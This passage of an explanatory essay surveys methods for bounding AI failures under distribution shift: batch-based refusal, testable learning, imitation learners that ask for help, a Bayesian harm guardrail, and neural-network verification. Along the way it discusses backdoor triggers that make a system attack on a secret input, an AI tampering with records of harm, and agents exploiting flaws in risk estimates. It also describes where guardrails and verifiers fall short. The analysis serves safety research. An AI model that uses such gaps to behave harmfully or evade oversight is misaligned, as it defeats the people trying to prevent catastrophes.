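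Suppose a developer uses Rejectron to predict whether the system fails on a given reference number, and knows that at most one number causes a failure. The possible rules are "never fails" and, for each number, "fails only on this one", which together form a class with a VC dimension of 1. After a million tests without a failure, the classifier predicts that the system never fails. A software update then puts fault B's number into one prompt in a thousand. In a batch of a million prompts, the rule "fails only on this number" disagrees with the classifier on 1,000 of them. If the developer set the threshold at one in 10,000, Rejectron refuses that number but accepts ordinary random numbers, because each appears only once.

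So the developer can block fault B without knowing about it, because its trigger has become suspiciously common. But if somebody pastes the number into only 50 of the million prompts, the number stays below the threshold and causes 50 failures. The developer also has to collect the batch before answering any of it, so if users need immediate replies, the refusals come too late for the first batch.

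An experiment with handwritten letters shows why it helps to look at the batch when deciding what to refuse. An attacker took one misclassified image of each of eight letters and submitted 3,000 nearly identical copies of each image. SelectiveNet, an earlier method that ignores the batch, had an error rate of 77% on this attack. A simple version of the new method kept both errors and refusals low at a suitable threshold.

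A high density ratio can mean many refusals here, but it does not weaken the bound on errors. Goldwasser and colleagues show that, for inputs at most Λ times as probable in deployment as under P, the share refused is at most Λ times the refusal rate under P. The learner may refuse all of the uncovered mass.

However, the bound is too loose for rare catastrophes. With d = 10 and a million inputs of each kind, it allows errors on about 7% of deployment inputs. Lowering this to one in a billion would take about 10²² labeled examples. A matching lower bound shows that, for some classes, no learner can do much better while keeping refusals equally rare. If the best rule in the class is wrong on one input in a million, no method can guarantee that errors and refusals both stay below about one in 2,800.

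### Refusing a whole deployment

*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) lets the learner accept or reject Q as a whole. If the learner accepts, its classifier must have a low error rate on Q with high probability. If Q is the same as P, the learner must accept with high probability, which rules out a learner that rejects everything.

One of their algorithms compares the moments of the two distributions, which are the averages of products of up to k input coordinates. It rejects if the moments differ noticeably, and otherwise fits a polynomial to the training data. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so if the moments match, its average is nearly the same under P and Q. A polynomial that fits well in training therefore fits well in use too, if polynomials can closely bound the correct rule from above and below.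 This condition is needed because of examples like the odd and even multiples, where the two sets of inputs look alike but have opposite labels.

The test evaluates the batch as a whole, so one never-sampled input among a million ordinary ones will barely affect the result. The system can accept the batch and fail on that input without violating the guarantee, which limits only the fraction of errors. The developer also has to repeat the test whenever Q changes.

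If no rule in the class is perfect, the error bound also includes a multiple of λ, the lowest combined error rate that any single rule in the class achieves on P and Q. Klivans and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable. But the developer cannot measure λ without labels from deployment, so an unfamiliar danger could make it large without anyone noticing. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a similar bound for refusing individual inputs. Roughly, if the learner refuses a fraction η of ordinary inputs, its error rate on accepted deployment inputs is at most

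(λ + training error)/η.

If the numerator is one in a million and the learner refuses 1% of ordinary inputs, the bound is one in 10,000.

Computation is another obstacle. Klivans and colleagues found efficient algorithms for simple rules, such as splitting the inputs with one flat boundary, when the training inputs follow a normal distribution. For some other natural classes of rules, any such algorithm needs time that grows exponentially with the number of input coordinates. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the positive results to neural networks with a fixed number of layers, again without assumptions about Q. But *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that if P is also unrestricted, accepting or rejecting whole distributions is as hard as accepting or rejecting individual inputs. An efficient method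 therefore needs assumptions about the training distribution, even for rules with one flat boundary. Nobody has shown that the text used to train language models meets such assumptions.

### Asking for help

An agent in the middle of a task has to do something, so it can't refuse an input and move on as a classifier can. When it is unsure, it can ask a person. *Learning When to Stop* (2026), which applies abstention to imitation learning, notes that any guarantee under arbitrary distribution shift needs either structural assumptions or a learner that doesn't always commit to an action.

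*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) analyzes a system that imitates a demonstrator and keeps learning during use. The system starts with a list of models of how the demonstrator behaves and updates their weights by Bayes' rule. At each step, it keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the total weight of all models with at least as much weight, including itself. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the kept models assigns to it, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

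Suppose one top model assigns probability 0.9 to the demonstrator sending an email and 0.1 to the demonstrator waiting, while another assigns 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator sends the email with probability 0.6, waits with probability 0.1, and asks with probability 0.3.

If the correct model starts with weight w, it stays among the top models forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. As long as it does, the imitator is never more likely than the demonstrator to take a given action on its own. The demonstrator might also choose that action when asked, so the action's total probability at any one step is at most twice the demonstrator's. An action the demonstrator would never take still has probability zero. As with quantilizers, these factors multiply over many steps, but each approaches 1 as questions become rare.

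This guarantee makes no assumption about which inputs arrive. If somebody shows the imitator the factors of RSA-2048 and its top models disagree about what the demonstrator would do, it will probably ask the demonstrator. If they agree and the correct model is among them, it acts as the demonstrator would. Earlier methods, such as those of Ross and colleagues, assume that the environment can restart, for example that a driving system gets a new car after every crash.

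The bound assumes that the correct model is on the list, rather than that deployment resembles testing. Cohen and colleagues accept that this assumption is often unrealistic, since no computer model matches a person exactly. If the correct model is missing, the remaining models could all agree on a disastrous action, and the imitator would take it without asking. A developer must also set α well below w without knowing w.

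Cohen and colleagues also limit the number of questions. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step and A is the number of possible actions, the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

A·α⁻³·(24/w + 12).

The imitator may therefore ask questions forever, but it asks them less and less often. In a simulated travel agency with 531,441 models of the demonstrator and α set to 10⁻¹⁴, it asked an average of about 487 questions in 32,768 steps. No client quit in any of the 20 runs. If all the models start with equal weight, the formula gives a limit of about 2 × 10⁵⁰ here, so the theorem does not explain why so few questions were enough.

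Their theorem about unlikely events is similarly weak in practice. It shows that events sufficiently unlikely under the demonstrator remain unlikely under the imitator. With two actions, 1,000 steps, w = 1/2 and α = 0.01, the bound falls below 1 only for events with a probability below about 10⁻²¹⁰⁰⁰ under the demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on w disappointing and suggest that better bounds may exist.

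### Low stakes and high stakes

The value of these guarantees depends on whether people can correct errors as they occur. In the podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (AXRP, 2022), Ziegler divides alignment into overseeing a system well and minimizing catastrophes, a division he credits mainly to Paul Christiano. In what Christiano calls a low-stakes setting, serious harm requires many bad decisions. Changes in Q still cause errors, but a developer can keep collecting new inputs and retraining the system to fix them before they add up to a disaster.

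Suppose an update puts fault B's number into one prompt in a thousand, and the developer fixes the problem within an hour. At ChatGPT's reported volume of 2.5 billion messages a day, the system would fail about 100,000 times before the fix. If each failure is a misprinted invoice, the company can apologize and send corrections. If a single failure could release a pathogen or give the system control of its own servers, the fix comes too late.

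Bounds on the fraction of errors and learning from mistakes during use both suit low-stakes settings. A system that learns from its mistakes may still fail the first time it encounters a new situation, even if it eventually handles every such situation correctly. When the stakes are high, the developer needs to stop a catastrophic action before the system takes it.

### Bounding the harm of one action

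*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) estimates the risk of each proposed action separately. It considers a set of theories about the world that all fit the data, one of which is correct, though nobody knows which. A majority vote among the theories could overrule the correct one. Relying on the most pessimistic theory would never understate the risk, but a single implausible theory could then block every action.

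Their compromise is to keep only the plausible theories, chosen by the same rule as the imitator's top models, and then use the most pessimistic of them. If the true theory starts with weight w, and α is below δw, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at all times and for every action,

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory kept.

A guardrail can compute the right-hand side before each action and block the action if the result is above a threshold. The theorem assumes that the true theory is on the list and starts with enough weight, but it does not require future inputs to resemble past ones.

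Suppose one theory is that an AI system is harmless, and another is that it will attack when it sees the factors of RSA-2048. Both predict the same behavior on every input so far, so the data cannot change their relative weights. When the factors arrive, the second theory predicts harm. If that theory is still on the list, the guardrail blocks the system, even if nobody has observed a failure.

But somebody could write a similar theory for any new input, such as a theory that the system will attack when it reads tomorrow's weather report. If all these theories stay on the list, the guardrail blocks everything unfamiliar, like the most cautious filter for reference numbers. Past data can't separate the reasonable suspicions from the silly ones, so the decision depends on the theories' initial weights.

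A developer who believes that the true theory starts with a weight of 1% and wants 95% confidence must set α below 0.0005. If the true weight is actually 10⁻¹⁰, the guarantee no longer holds. The true theory may be missing from the list, and if it was the only one to predict harm, the guardrail will allow a dangerous action. Lowering α below 5 × 10⁻¹² would restore the guarantee, but it would also admit many strange theories and probably block most useful actions. Bengio and colleagues prove another bound that needs no cutoff but divides by δw, which is 0.0005 with the developer's original numbers. A theory with a current weight of 0.1% that is certain of harm would then give a bound of 2, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

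In a simulated game with ten actions, where a reward above a certain level causes an explosion, the guardrail blocked few actions when α was near 1, and explosions were frequent. When α was near 0, it blocked almost everything, so explosions were rare but the player earned little. Even a guardrail that knew the true probabilities allowed many explosions when its threshold was 10%, because 25 actions with a 10% risk each give a 93% chance of at least one explosion. To keep the expected number of catastrophes in a billion actions below one, a developer would need a threshold of about 10⁻⁹ and estimates that are reliable at that level.

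The method could also help when an AI system might tamper with the evidence of harm. A theory that predicts harm and a theory that predicts recorded harm make the same predictions until the records become inaccurate. With a low enough α, both are likely to stay on the list until then. If tampering also counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail could block the first attempt to tamper.

Nobody can yet run this guardrail on realistic theories of the world. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to approximate the calculation, but these networks could be wrong on exactly the inputs that matter. Bengio and colleagues also ask how to stop an agent from learning to exploit errors in the risk estimate. Testing on familiar inputs would not resolve either concern.

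### Proofs about every input

Formal verification replaces a failure probability with a statement about every input in a specified set X:

for every x in X, C(M(x)) = 0.

If the system never fails on inputs in X, the failure probability in deployment is at most the share of inputs outside X, whatever Q is. A proof about all 40-digit numbers would cover fault B's trigger along with every other number. If the system had the fault, a verifier might find the trigger by working through the network's calculations, although random testing never could.

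Most verifiers calculate the range of values that each part of a network can produce. For example, a network with one input x between 0 and 1 might output max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.5). The first term lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so treating them separately gives an output range of −0.5 to 1. Splitting the inputs at 0.5 proves that the output never exceeds 0.5, because it equals x in the lower half and 0.5 in the upper half. Large networks can require enormous numbers of such splits.

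*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the problems researchers currently use to compare verifiers. The table shows some of them.

| Network | Parameters | Numbers in the input | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction of aircraft component lifetimes | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | Predictions stay in a given range, or change in the right direction |
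| Image generator joined to a second network that judges its images | 500,000–68 million | 5 | The judged distance to a car is close to the requested distance |
| Small vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | The label stays the same if each pixel value changes by at most 1/255 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | About 150,000 | The label stays the same after small changes to one or more pixels |

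Verifiers cannot necessarily prove every property listed for a network in the table. The vision transformers are closest in design to language models, but they have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of ordinary images correctly. The competition's sentence classifier has about 4,000 parameters and receives each sentence as 30 numbers. Eleven teams entered in 2026, up from eight in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Most of the listed properties concern small regions around particular inputs, which is very different from covering every prompt a chatbot might receive.

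Cryptographic triggers make proofs difficult too. If a system fails when it sees a factor of RSA-2048, a verifier could not prove the system safe and could find a counterexample only by factoring the number, so it would probably run out of time and return "unknown". A developer could treat "unknown" as a reason not to deploy, but this would also hold back a system that fails only on a text with an all-zero hash, even if no such text exists.

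The backdoor theorems of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also imply that, for the training methods they cover, an efficient verifier that never approves a network with one of their backdoors must withhold approval from nearly all honestly trained networks too. Otherwise, anyone could use the verifier to tell the two kinds of network apart, which the theorems show is infeasible.

Even a successful proof applies to a mathematical description of the network, while computers round their calculations. Ladner and colleagues tightened their rules on rounding in 2026. They note that results very close to a limit can still depend on how a computer runs the network. Engineers can manage this by requiring a safety margin, but specifying precisely what the proof should rule out is much harder.

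The image generator in the table is supposed to show a car at the requested distance, but its designers had no formula for how far away a car looks in a picture. They used a second network to estimate the distance, so a proof shows only that the two networks agree. A developer could similarly join a language model to a catastrophe detector and prove that the detector never fires. That proof would be valid even if the model produced a dangerous engineering plan that the detector didn't recognize.

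A better definition of catastrophe would have to describe what happens after people act on an output. Bengio and colleagues cite a proposal for AI with quantitative safety guarantees, in which a verifier checks actions against a model of the world and a specification of unacceptable outcomes. A developer could state the goal more directly this way, but the guarantee would depend on the world model being right in situations nobody has seen.

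### Limiting what the system can receive

A proof about X is useful only if deployment inputs stay in X, and a developer can sometimes enforce this. For a collision-avoidance network with five numerical inputs, a short program can check that each number is within its permitted range and hand control to a simpler system if any number isn't. This makes the uncovered mass zero without relying on a forecast about the product's users.

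If the permitted set is small enough, the developer can test every input instead of using a verifier. A form with six menus of ten options each allows a million inputs, all of which a developer can test, but a text box that accepts 100 letters and spaces allows about 10¹⁴³. If the system can give different outputs for the same input, the tests must also cover its random choices.

Removing unnecessary information can also help. The developer in the 40-digit example could take the reference number out of each prompt before the system sees it and add it back to the reply afterward. Fault B would still exist, but no reference number could trigger it. Blocking long numbers would keep out the factors of RSA-2048 in their usual form. But a sender could spell them out in words or split them across several messages, so the developer would have to restrict whole conversations, not just individual prompts.

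These restrictions work best for narrow products. People want general-purpose assistants to read new documents, search the web and use unfamiliar tools, all of which let in inputs that nobody has listed. A developer can limit each of these abilities, but every limit makes the assistant less useful, and competitors may not impose the same limits.

Even after engineers check a system's response to every possible input, the effects of those responses can change. Suppose an industrial control system can receive only a million inputs, and engineers have checked its response to each one. A renovation then connects valve 3 to a different tank. The same input still produces the instruction to open valve 3, but opening it now causes an explosion. The engineers would have to check all million responses again against the renovated plant.
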